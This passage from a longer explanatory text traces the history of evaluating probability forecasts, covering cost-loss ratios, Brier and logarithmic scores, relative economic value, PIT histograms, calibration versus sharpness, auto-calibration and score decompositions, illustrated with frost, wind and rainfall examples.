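Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains that the weight on a ratio combines how many users have it with how much they stand to lose. The Brier score therefore suits a population with evenly spread ratios and equal losses. Levinstein's example is a person who will be offered a bet that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. The logarithmic score suits people with a lot at stake at extreme probabilities, such as homeowners insuring against fire. But the fit isn't perfect, because it also distinguishes sharply between probabilities of one in a million and one in ten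 million, which few homeowners would act on differently.

Richardson collected the few published estimates of users' cost-loss ratios, which were 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. None of these exceeds 0.125, but the Brier score puts seven-eighths of its weight on ratios above that value. A handful of studies can't describe all users of weather forecasts, but they suggest that the Brier score mostly reflects decisions that few people face.

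The choice of weights can change how forecasters rank. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten members of the public who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between their rankings under the Brier and logarithmic scores was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The person ranked third under the Brier score ranked last under the logarithmic score, after some extreme forecasts turned out wrong. With so few people and events, chance could account for much of this.

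Merkle and Steyvers's larger comparison is more persuasive. They checked how many of 624 forecasters did worse than the average of everyone's forecasts. The average beat 519 of them (83%) under the Brier score, but only 333 (53%) under a strictly proper score with most of its weight on low ratios. The average forecast was good at predicting that things would stay as they were, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that then happened. Users who would protect against even a small chance of change therefore had less reason to prefer it.

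Such reversals can occur even between forecasters whose probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an example in which one such forecaster does at least as well as another under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score, which gives more weight to ratios near 0.5.

### Quality and value

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's judgement. Quality is agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Value is the benefit that decision makers gain from using the forecasts. A forecaster who honestly reports a poor judgement produces a consistent forecast of low quality, and an excellent frost forecast has no value to a grower who cannot protect her crop. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in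 *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value".

Murphy also warned that a forecast's value may not rise steadily with its quality if one measures only a single aspect of quality. Suppose the strawberry grower faces a true frost chance of 12%, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 9%. The 9% forecast is closer and has the better expected Brier score, but the grower would then leave her crop uncovered and expect to lose 120 euros. The 20% forecast would lead her to spend 100 euros on protection.

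To measure value, one needs something to compare it with. Richardson developed a measure of relative economic value in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), which became a journal article in 2000. Let E_F be a user's average expense when acting on the forecasts. Let E_C be the expense under the better of two fixed policies, always protecting or never protecting, which requires knowing only how common the event is. Let E_P be the expense with perfect forecasts. The relative value is

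V = (E_C − E_F) / (E_C − E_P).

It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that save the user nothing. It is negative if the user would do better to ignore the forecasts.

Suppose frost occurs on 20 of 100 nights. The forecaster gives a 5% chance on 60 nights, of which 3 have frost; 25% on 20 nights, of which 5 have frost; and 60% on 20 nights, of which 12 have frost. The strawberry grower covers her crop on the 40 nights with a chance of 25% or more, for 4,000 euros, and loses 3,000 euros to the 3 frosts on the other nights, an average of 70 euros a night over all 100 nights. The apple grower heats only on the 60% nights, for 8,000 euros, and loses another 8,000 euros to the 8 frosts on the other nights. The table also shows the results if the forecaster says only "yes" when frost is more likely than not and "no" otherwise.

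| Average expense per night, in euros | Strawberry grower | Apple grower |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy | 100 | 200 |
| Perfect forecasts | 20 | 80 |
| Probability forecasts | 70 | 160 |
| Yes/no forecasts | 100 | 160 |
| Relative value of probability forecasts | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Relative value of yes/no forecasts | 0 | 0.33 |

The yes/no forecasts have no value to the strawberry grower, who could do as well by covering her crop every night. They happen to suit the apple grower, because the "yes" nights are exactly the nights when he should heat. Probabilities let each grower apply the right threshold. The growers can use them without adjustment here because frost occurred as often as the forecaster said it would. Foster and Hart prove more generally that, over a long sequence of forecasts whose probabilities match the observed frequencies, no user with bounded gains and losses could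 have done better by consistently replacing the action recommended at a given probability with another.

These probability forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.114, compared with 0.16 for saying 20% every night, which gives a skill score of 0.29. This skill score equals the share of the possible savings that a population with equal losses and evenly spread cost-loss ratios would obtain, a connection that Richardson credits to Murphy's work in 1966. The share varies widely between users. Someone with a ratio of 0.2 obtains 56% of the possible savings, while someone with a ratio of 0.03 obtains nothing, because the forecast chance never falls low enough to make protection unnecessary.

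Richardson found similar differences in real forecasts. He examined ECMWF's five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day during the winter of 2001–02. A single model run had a relative value of up to 0.4 for users with ratios near 0.3, but none for those below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions, had more value for every user who could benefit and helped a much wider range of users. For rain above 20 mm, which occurred about 2% of the time, the ensemble's Brier skill score was only 0.06, yet the users it served best obtained about 60% of the possible savings.

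The choice of score can affect how a weather centre spends its computing time. In an idealized calculation, Richardson found that the Brier skill score improved little beyond 30 to 50 ensemble members. But when he gave more weight to users with low cost-loss ratios and considered an event with a 1% frequency, he found that several hundred members could be worthwhile. A centre that looked only at the Brier score might conclude that a larger ensemble was a waste of money.

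For temperature and other numerical quantities, the CRPS applies the Brier score's even weighting of cost-loss ratios at every threshold. Richardson pointed out in a 2014 talk that the CRPS therefore covers all events as well as all cost-loss ratios.

### Economic measures and tailored rewards

Economists began judging forecasts this way later than meteorologists did. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, Granger and Pesaran (1996) proposed judging forecasts by the average value a decision maker actually obtains from them. In a later paper, *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, they noted that meteorologists had continued to use decision theory for this purpose, while textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

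The paper also connects a weather score with a finance test of whether an investor can time the market. The Kuipers score is the share of events that a forecaster correctly predicted minus the share of non-events for which she gave a false alarm. Suppose share prices rise in 60% of months and an adviser always predicts a rise. The adviser is right 60% of the time but scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the advice doesn't help an investor decide when to buy. In the cost-loss model, the Kuipers score equals the relative value to the user who benefits most, whose cost-loss ratio equals the event's frequency. For investors, even a good score may not mean a profit, since trading costs can absorb the gains.

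Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, showed that squared error places highly restrictive and rather unrealistic conditions on a user's preferences. They found that these conditions are not justified by the common argument that any smooth loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum.

A user who pays an expert for probabilities can use a score to set the payment. Robert Winkler had argued that, because the user and the expert face different situations, only a logarithmic payment can both keep the expert honest and evaluate the expert from the user's position. Johnstone, Jose and Winkler (2011), in *Tailored scoring rules for probabilities*, addressed this problem by building the payment from a particular user's decision and utility. Their rules encourage honest reports and also reward more decisive probabilities in a way that reflects their usefulness to the user.

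A gambler provides a simple case. She divides all her money between "frost" and "no frost", and the bookmaker doubles whatever she placed on the side that wins. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so that doubling her money is always worth the same to her. If she places a share f on frost, her final wealth is 2f times her original wealth when frost comes and 2(1 − f) times when it doesn't. With a frost probability of p, her expected utility is, apart from a constant,

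p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest at f = p, so she should bet 25% of her money on frost tonight. If the expert's reward is the gambler's utility, it equals a constant minus the logarithmic score. This reward is strictly proper because every change in the probability changes the bet. A reward based on the strawberry grower's decision would not be strictly proper, because she can only cover the crop or leave it uncovered.

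Many decisions have no such simple formula, so Johnstone and colleagues also calculate rewards numerically and suggest showing them to the expert as a table or graph. But the expert must still respond to the rewards as the theory assumes. Many psychological models suggest that people give some probabilities too much or too little weight when making choices. Carvalho (2015) showed that such a person would misreport even under a proper score adjusted to their own utility.

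### When users' costs are unknown

Tailored rules require a user who can state her utility. Merkle and Steyvers note that stating a utility is difficult in complex situations and may be impossible when many people use the same forecast. Tailoring a score to their own forecasts of world events would have required strong assumptions about who would use them. Richardson acknowledges that little is known about most weather users' circumstances. Costs can also change from one occasion to the next. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* allows for losses that build up over successive events and for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. It finds that the value of forecasts depends heavily on the assumptions about compounding.

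*Forecasting and loss functions*, an article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, argues that a single forecast has too many uses for anyone to match the measure used to fit a model with the one used to judge it, and that there is little evidence that matching them would change which method performs best. The practical difficulty is real, but the claim about performance concerns forecasting competitions. The reversals that Merkle and Steyvers found show that it doesn't hold for probability forecasts in general.

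Standard scores also require assumptions about users. Averaging Brier scores assumes that users' cost-loss ratios are evenly spread and their losses are equal. Even a rough idea of the real costs may improve on this. If all users' ratios are below 0.2, for example, a forecaster who says 65% when the chance is 50% does them no harm. The Brier score nevertheless penalizes this error more than saying 12% when the chance is 2%, which could mislead many of them. Merkle and Steyvers suggest first choosing a typical ratio. In their data, when that ratio was between about 0.2 and 0.8, the spread of weights around it made little difference to the rankings. The spread mattered more at extreme ratios, which is a problem for weather forecasts because nearly all published estimates of their users' ratios are below 0.125.

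Users may also find it easier to express preferences than to list costs. Richardson describes asking a user to choose between a certain result, such as paying for protection, and a gamble between the best and worst results. The probability at which she is indifferent between the two gives her threshold, so she doesn't have to estimate costs in money.

When even that is impractical, an analyst can calculate the expense of using each forecaster at every cost-loss ratio and let users look up their own. If one forecaster has the lower expense at every ratio, no user in the cost-loss model has a reason to prefer the other, and the analyst can establish this without knowing any user's costs. Statisticians later extended this approach to quantiles and other point forecasts.

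## From coverage checks to calibration and sharpness, 1984 to 2007

While meteorologists worked out what forecasts are worth to their users, statisticians and economists developed checks that need no information about users. These checks compare past forecasts with the outcomes that followed. If a forecaster's distributions are right, the outcomes should look like random draws from them.

The statistician Philip Dawid gave this approach its guiding rule in 1984. His prequential principle (from "predictive" and "sequential") is that one should judge forecasters only by the forecasts they issued and the outcomes that followed. The rule applies equally to experts and computer models, and it covers forecasts that no model produced. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) gives the example of the inflation probabilities that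 the Survey of Professional Forecasters has recorded since 1968.

### Tests of coverage

The simplest check of this kind is to calculate the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecaster's 90% intervals. According to Christoffersen's *Evaluating interval forecasts* (1998), most earlier work checked only this overall rate, known as unconditional coverage. The overall rate can be right even if the intervals are wrong every night.

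Suppose half of all nights are settled, with a standard deviation of 2 °C in the minimum temperature, and half are unsettled, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. A forecaster who knows the mean but ignores this difference can issue the mean plus or minus 5.2 °C as her 90% interval every night. Her intervals contain the minimum on 99% of settled nights and 81% of unsettled ones, or 90% overall. A grower who relies on them on an unsettled night faces a 19% chance that the minimum will fall outside the interval, almost twice the stated 10%.

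Unsettled weather comes in spells, so this forecaster's misses will come in clusters. Christoffersen therefore required misses to occur independently of one another as well as at the right rate. One of his tests compares the chance of a miss after a miss with the chance of a miss after a hit. Suppose 20 of 200 intervals miss, exactly the right number, but 10 of those misses come the night after another miss. A miss then followed 10 of the 20 misses but only 10 of the 179 hits that had a following night. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better two separate miss rates fit the record than a single rate does. Here the statistic is about 25, and with independent misses it would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the intervals clearly fail.

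But a forecaster can pass both tests without knowing anything about the weather. Each evening she could roll a ten-sided die and issue an interval covering the whole temperature scale on nine of the faces, and the single point 50 °C on the tenth. Nine-tenths of her intervals would contain the minimum, and her misses would be independent because the rolls are, but the intervals would be useless to a gardener. Tests that use only the sequence of hits and misses cannot detect this, whereas a test that also used the intervals would show that the wide ones never miss and the points always do.

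### The probability integral transform

Even if a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, the same forecaster's 50% or 99% intervals may not have the right coverage. Dawid suggested a way to check all levels together, and Diebold and colleagues popularized it. For each forecast, one computes the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the probability the forecaster gave to values at or below the outcome y. For tonight's temperature forecast, a minimum of −1 °C has a PIT of about 0.16.

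If the outcome Y is a draw from F, its PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, F(Y) is at most 0.3 exactly when Y is at or below the 30% quantile of F, which happens with probability 0.3, and the same holds for every other level. A histogram of many PIT values should therefore be flat, whatever the shapes of the individual forecasts and however much they change from night to night.

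The shape of a histogram that isn't flat suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. If they are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and biased forecasts produce a slope. The histogram also shows coverage, because an outcome lies inside the central 90% interval exactly when its PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95. *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables* (Gneiting, 2004), presented at a workshop on forecast verification, states that a flat histogram means prediction intervals at all levels have the right coverage. For ensembles, meteorologists use the closely related rank histogram, which shows how often the observation falls below all the runs, between the lowest two, and so on.

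Diebold and colleagues tested whether forecasts were correct because they saw no way to rank incorrect ones that would satisfy every user. Suppose the truth is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of 2, and another has the right standard deviation but a mean of 1. A user who needs the mean prefers the first, while a user who needs the average square of the outcome prefers the second. Both users would be satisfied with the correct distribution. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008) points out that the PIT can be used to test for correctness without knowing the true distribution or any user's losses.

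For forecasts one step ahead, correct distributions produce PIT values that are independent as well as uniform, so Diebold and colleagues checked for both. They simulated 8,000 daily financial returns whose volatility changed over time, and used the first half to build forecasts for the second. One forecast was the overall distribution of the first 4,000 returns, repeated every day. Its PIT histogram was almost perfectly flat. But when they plotted correlations across nearby days, the squared deviations of the PIT values from their average were strongly correlated, which showed that the forecast did not account for the changes in volatility.

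They then applied both checks to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, fitting models to 1962–1978 and forecasting 4,298 days from 1979 to 1995. A fixed normal distribution failed both. A model that let volatility depend on recent returns removed the evidence of neglected volatility, but too many outcomes still fell in the middle and the tails of its forecast distributions. Replacing its normal distribution with a fatter-tailed one improved the histogram slightly.

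### Four forecasters with the same coverage

By the early 2000s the PIT histogram was a standard check. In 2001 the meteorologist Thomas Hamill described a forecaster whose histogram is nearly flat even though all his forecasts are wrong. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery built a simulation around this example in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007).

On each of 10,000 occasions, a computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One can think of μ as everything anyone could know about the current state of the atmosphere. The outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and four forecasters compete to predict it.

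- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of all outcomes taken together.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin, and issues an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it shifted up or down by 1.
- Hamill's forecaster picks one of three errors at random. He shifts the true distribution up by 0.5, shifts it down by 0.5, or leaves it in place and raises its variance to 1.69.

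All four histograms were essentially flat, and the coverage of their intervals was almost the same.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
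| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

The intervals of Hamill's forecaster contain close to 90% of outcomes because his errors offset each other. The calculated share is about 86% for his shifted intervals and about 97% for his widened ones. He shifts two times in three, so the average is 89.5%.

Interval width distinguishes the forecasters even though coverage does not. The climatological forecaster's 90% intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's. Both proper scores rank the ideal forecaster first, followed by Hamill's, the unfocused and the climatological forecaster. The climatological forecaster's forecasts are correct given the information he uses. Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused forecaster are wrong every time, but they score better than he does because they know roughly where the outcome will be.

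Gneiting and colleagues concluded that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is statistical agreement between the forecasts and the outcomes, so assessing it requires both. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which one can measure before any outcome is known. Calibration comes first, because the sharpness of the narrow frost forecast is a fault if the temperature is less certain than the forecast implies. They mainly recommended that anyone ranking forecasters routinely report sharpness, since several published comparisons had relied on point forecasts and flat histograms alone.

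### Three kinds of calibration

Gneiting and colleagues defined three versions of "agreement" for the case where each occasion has its own distribution and only one outcome. Here F_t is the forecast on occasion t, and G_t is the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. All three definitions concern averages over a long run of T occasions.

Probabilistic calibration concerns quantiles. The true chance of an outcome at or below the forecaster's 30% quantile may differ from night to night, but it must average 30%, and likewise for every level p:

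(1/T) × [G₁(F₁⁻¹(p)) + … + G_T(F_T⁻¹(p))] → p.

Under mild conditions this is the same as a flat PIT histogram.

Marginal calibration requires that, for any fixed threshold such as 0 °C, the average forecast probability of a value at or below the threshold equal the observed frequency of such values. To check this, one averages the forecast cumulative distributions and compares the result with the cumulative distribution of the observed outcomes. Meteorologists would say that the forecast climate has to match the real one.

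Exceedance calibration also starts from a threshold x. On each occasion, the forecast gives a probability F_t(x), and nature's distribution reaches that same probability at some value. Exceedance calibration requires these values to average x. It has no obvious test on real data, because it requires knowing nature's distribution, and it has mostly been of theoretical interest.

Two more forecasters help show that the three are separate. The sign-biased forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean −μ and variance 1. The mean-biased forecaster randomly adds 1 to μ or subtracts 1 from it.

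| Forecaster | Probabilistic | Marginal | Exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | yes | yes | no |
| Unfocused | yes | no | no |
| Sign-biased | no | yes | yes |
| Mean-biased | no | no | yes |

The unfocused forecaster has a flat histogram, but his forecasts taken together have a variance of 2.5 while the outcomes have a variance of 2, so he predicts extreme values too often. The sign-biased forecaster has the opposite problem. Positive and negative values of μ are equally common, so his forecasts together match the climate exactly, but he predicts warmth when it is about to be cold, and his 90% intervals contain only about 54% of outcomes. His forecasts would give a user a realistic picture of a typical year but would not help with tomorrow's weather.

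### Wind forecasts at Stateline

Gneiting and colleagues admitted that simulated forecasters are caricatures, so they also compared three real methods. Each method produced 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of hourly average wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington, from May to November 2003.

The persistence method uses the latest wind speed as its point forecast and adds the 19 most recent errors of such forecasts to it to get a distribution. The autoregressive method, a standard one since the 1980s, removes the daily cycle and uses recent speeds at the site to predict a normal distribution. The regime-switching method also uses measurements from two other weather towers, at Goodnoe Hills and Kennewick. It identifies the prevailing type of weather and applies a model specific to that type.

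| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The autoregressive method's 90% intervals had the best coverage and the regime-switching method's had the worst. But the regime-switching intervals were about 20% narrower, and the method had a lower CRPS than the autoregressive one in all seven months, which would have a probability of 1 in 128 if the two were equally good. The autoregressive method's good coverage was also partly luck in the choice of level. Its 50% intervals contained too many outcomes, and its PIT histogram had a hump.

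The regime-switching intervals covered less than 90% of outcomes, but this shortfall explains only a small part of why they were narrower. If the errors are roughly normal, matching the autoregressive method's coverage would require making them about 6% wider, and they would still be 14% narrower than the autoregressive ones. In his 2004 talk, Gneiting had also compared the two methods by the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for each miss, and the regime-switching method again did better every month.

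The example also shows a problem with the principle. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, examined the common rule of choosing the shortest intervals among those with correct coverage. Taken strictly, the rule rejects any forecaster whose coverage falls even slightly below the nominal level, and it cannot rank two forecasters who both fall short. At Stateline it would have left only the autoregressive method. Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so comparing them requires a way to trade off calibration against sharpness, which a proper score provides.

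The calibration checks were still useful for finding faults. Comparing the forecast and actual climates showed that all three methods gave some probability to a wind speed of zero, though hourly averages below 1 m/s almost never occurred. Correcting this in the regime-switching distributions brought a small but consistent improvement.

### Would better tests have been enough?

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that the 2007 simulation was unrealistic. Economic forecasters usually predict a series from its past, and today's value depends on yesterday's. In the simulation, every occasion is independent of the last, so the checks for independence that economists run alongside the histogram have no dependence to detect. They therefore considered the example a poor basis for calling existing methods inadequate. They offered a more realistic example, in which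 fuller tests did distinguish the forecasters, and saw no need for a separate criterion of sharpness.

Their tests use what the forecaster knew. If a forecast makes full use of some information, its PIT values should be unrelated to that information. The climatological forecaster, who ignores μ, fails this test badly. His PIT values, converted to standard normal quantiles, have a correlation of 0.71 with μ. When μ is 1, for example, the outcome lies above his median 84% of the time.

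That is a fair reply to the claim that calibration tests can't separate the four forecasters, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose between them. A user who sees only forecasts and outcomes doesn't know μ, and the climatological forecaster may not have known it either. If he did not, he used all the information he had and passes every test based on it, but the ideal forecaster is still the better one to follow. Gneiting and colleagues had taken this user's position from the start, and said that forecasters should be judged on absolute performance, whatever information each had.

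The economist Alexander Tsyplakov argued in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (2011), a comment on the exchange, that neither side had defined calibration generally enough. He also showed by example that PIT tests can fail even in a time series. Each value in his series is a function of the previous one, plus a little noise. The function is so complicated that the series looks like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ordinary tests accept that distribution as a forecast. But someone who knows the function can predict the next value closely. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, her expected CRPS is a tenth of the standard normal forecast's. Comparing average scores would show this immediately, provided that someone had submitted the better forecast. Tsyplakov considered calibration tests good for finding out how to improve a model, and proper scores the natural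 way to choose between models. He agreed with Mitchell and Wallis that a separate criterion of sharpness is somewhat excessive, since a proper score already combines calibration and sharpness.

Later work found a middle course for users who have several forecasters' forecasts. They can test each forecaster against the information in the others' forecasts. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) develops tests of this kind for numerical outcomes. A user who also has the ideal forecaster's forecasts can detect that the climatological forecaster ignores μ, without observing μ directly.

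### Auto-calibration and the sharpness principle

Gneiting and colleagues had also conjectured that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration would lead to the ideal forecast, but they left open how strict the calibration would have to be. A weaker version of the conjecture was that no sufficiently calibrated forecaster could be sharper than the ideal one.

They already knew that a flat PIT histogram was not a strict enough test. In their counterexample, with temperatures added here, nights alternate between rough ones, with a true standard deviation of 4 °C, and quiet ones, with 1 °C. A forecaster who knows the mean issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions each night, with standard deviations of 4 and 2 °C on rough nights and 2 and 1 °C on quiet ones. Her forecasts are too narrow on rough nights and too wide on quiet ones, but the errors cancel exactly and her histogram is flat.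 Her 90% intervals have an average width of about 7.8 °C, compared with 8.2 °C for the ideal forecaster, who issues the true distribution each night. Choosing the sharpest forecaster with a flat histogram would therefore favour her over the ideal forecaster.

*On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) reports that it is hard to find natural examples where the strong version of the principle holds under probabilistic calibration, and that the search for a suitable notion of calibration is still open. It also calls average variance a somewhat arbitrary measure of sharpness.

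Tsyplakov resolved this in 2011 with a stricter notion, which he named auto-calibration. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, for every distribution F she issues, the outcomes on the occasions when she issues F are distributed as F. Users can then use each of her forecasts without correcting it.

The proof uses a quantity H from the theory of proper scores, where H(F) is the penalty a forecaster expects when she believes F and reports it. When an auto-calibrated forecaster issues F, the outcomes follow F, so her average penalty on those occasions is H(F). Her overall score is then the average of H(F) over all her forecasts, which depends only on the forecasts. H(F) also measures spread. For the CRPS, it is half the average distance between two independent draws from F. The auto-calibrated forecaster with the best expected score is therefore also the sharpest. The ideal forecast has the best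 expected score under every proper rule, so it is the sharpest auto-calibrated forecast. In the 2007 simulation, the ideal and climatological forecasters are both auto-calibrated, and the formula gives them long-run CRPS values of 0.56 and 0.80, close to the simulated 0.56 and 0.78.

The other two forecasters are not auto-calibrated, and we can detect this from forecasts and outcomes alone. When Hamill's forecaster issues the wide distribution, outcomes fall inside his 90% intervals 97% of the time. The unfocused forecaster's miscalibration is harder to detect. Suppose he issues an equal mixture of two distributions centred on 1 and 2. Values of μ near 0 are more common, so the true centre is 1 in about 82% of such cases, and the outcomes are lower on average than he predicts.

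For a yes/no event, auto-calibration means, for example, that frost occurs on 25% of the nights when its forecast probability is 25%. This is equivalent to probabilistic calibration, but with three or more outcomes auto-calibration is stricter. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, proved this with an example that can be read as a seasonal outlook, in which the forecaster issues each of three forecasts equally often.

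| Forecast for cold, average, mild | Actual frequency of cold, average, mild |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Over all seasons, each category has an average forecast probability of one third and occurs a third of the time, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated. She is also probabilistically calibrated. But the forecast in every row is wrong. For example, when she gives an average season a 50% chance, it occurs 80% of the time.

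Auto-calibration is hard to check. A temperature forecaster seldom issues exactly the same distribution twice, so there are rarely several outcomes to compare with any one distribution. Tsyplakov accepted that this makes the sharpness principle difficult to apply, and valued it mainly for the insight. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) credits him with the proof and presents a more general principle, based on splitting a score into parts.

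### Splitting a score into parts

An average score shows which forecaster did better but not why. In 1973 Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into components, and Stefan Siegert later interpreted Murphy's result as a method that also works for other scores. The method requires the average scores of three sets of forecasts.

Start with the forecasts as issued. Next, recalibrate them by replacing each probability with the frequency of the event on the occasions when the forecaster gave that probability. Finally, take the constant forecast that always states the overall frequency. Miscalibration (MCB) is the amount by which recalibrating improves the original score. Discrimination (DSC) is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant one. Uncertainty (UNC) is the score of the constant forecast, which depends only on the outcomes. It follows that

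average score = MCB − DSC + UNC.

The forecaster in the growers' example gave frost chances of 5%, 25% and 60%, which matched the observed frequencies over 100 nights. We can compare her with a colleague who sorts the nights the same way but says 80% where she says 60%, and with someone who says 20% every night.

| Forecasts | MCB | DSC | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 25% and 60% | 0 | 0.046 | 0.160 | 0.114 |
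| 5%, 25% and 80% | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| 20% every night | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The colleague separates risky nights from safe ones just as well and only needs to correct his probabilities. The constant forecaster is already calibrated and can improve only by learning more about the weather. Discrimination plays the same role here as sharpness in the 2007 principle, but a forecaster cannot raise it by exaggerating.

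Replacing each probability with its observed frequency fails when every forecast is different. Each probability then occurs only once, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1, depending on the outcome. The recalibrated forecasts are therefore perfect, and the entire original score counts as miscalibration. The old remedy was to group similar probabilities into bins, but the results depend on the bin boundaries.

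Timo Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Alexander Jordan proposed a better method in 2021. It assumes only that the actual chance of an event should never fall as the forecast rises. The method, isotonic regression, lists the outcomes in order of forecast probability and averages neighbours wherever a higher value comes before a lower one. Suppose the forecasts for five nights are 5, 20, 30, 60 and 80%, and frost occurs on the second, fourth and fifth. The outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so both become 0.5, and the recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The average Brier score falls from 0.187 to 0.100, which makes the miscalibration 0.087. Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative, and the method needs no bins. But with so few nights, most of that 0.087 could be chance, because the recalibrated forecasts are fitted to the same outcomes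 used to score them. Even a perfect forecaster would usually show some miscalibration.

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) used this split to compare day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. Forecasters in Brussels and Dublin tended to overestimate the probability of flares. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had the best Brier score of the four forecasters they examined closely, 0.144, with excellent calibration and the best discrimination. For contests with many entrants, they recommend plotting each entrant's discrimination against its miscalibration.

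A similar method for full distributions took longer to develop. Candille and Talagrand had extended Murphy's decomposition to the CRPS in 2005, but their version has the same defect when all forecasts differ. An earlier method by Hans Hersbach, popular for weather ensembles, can produce negative discrimination. One can also split the Brier score at each threshold, or the quantile score at each level, and add up the parts, but this never treats the distribution as a whole. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) applies the isotonic idea to the distributions themselves. One distribution ranks below another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as high a probability to values at or below that threshold. The recalibrated forecasts are the set of distributions with the lowest average CRPS among all sets that respect the ranking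 of the original forecasts.

A test of the methods used one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport from an ensemble of 52 runs. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was 0.75 and the uncertainty was 1.21.

| Method of recalibration | Miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Hersbach | 0.08 |
| Brier scores, threshold by threshold | 0.16 |
| Quantile scores, level by level | 0.18 |
| Isotonic, whole distributions | 0.34 |
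| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 |

The last figure equals the whole score, so it is useless. The isotonic figure implies a discrimination of 0.80, so the ensemble distinguished wet days from dry ones well but lost much of the benefit through poor calibration. Arnold and colleagues proved that their measure is never smaller than the two that work threshold by threshold or level by level, because it tests for a stricter kind of calibration. An analyst who used Hersbach's figure would have thought that correcting the ensemble would help little.

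The isotonic method requires forecasts that can be ranked, but many pairs cannot be. Tonight's forecast, for example, gives more probability than the narrow frost forecast to values below −1 °C but less to values below 5 °C. Normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross like this somewhere. If few pairs are comparable, the recalibrated forecasts again come close to reproducing the outcomes. The crossing is often far out in a tail. In that case, Arnold and colleagues cut off the distributions beyond the range of the observed outcomes, at points chosen so that the average CRPS changes by less than a thousandth.

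## Gneiting's case for matching the score to the question, 2009 to 2011

Many organisations need a single number, even when their forecasters could issue a whole distribution. A shop, for example, has to order a definite quantity of stock. In 2009 the economists Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams pointed out that people who ask for a "best prediction" seldom define "best", so one forecaster may report the mean of her distribution, another the median and another a high quantile. Gneiting took up the point in his paper on point forecasts, which he circulated in 2010 and published in 2011. He showed that the usual way of comparing such forecasts can rank a skilled forecaster below a foolish one.

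### Three forecasters of a volatile asset

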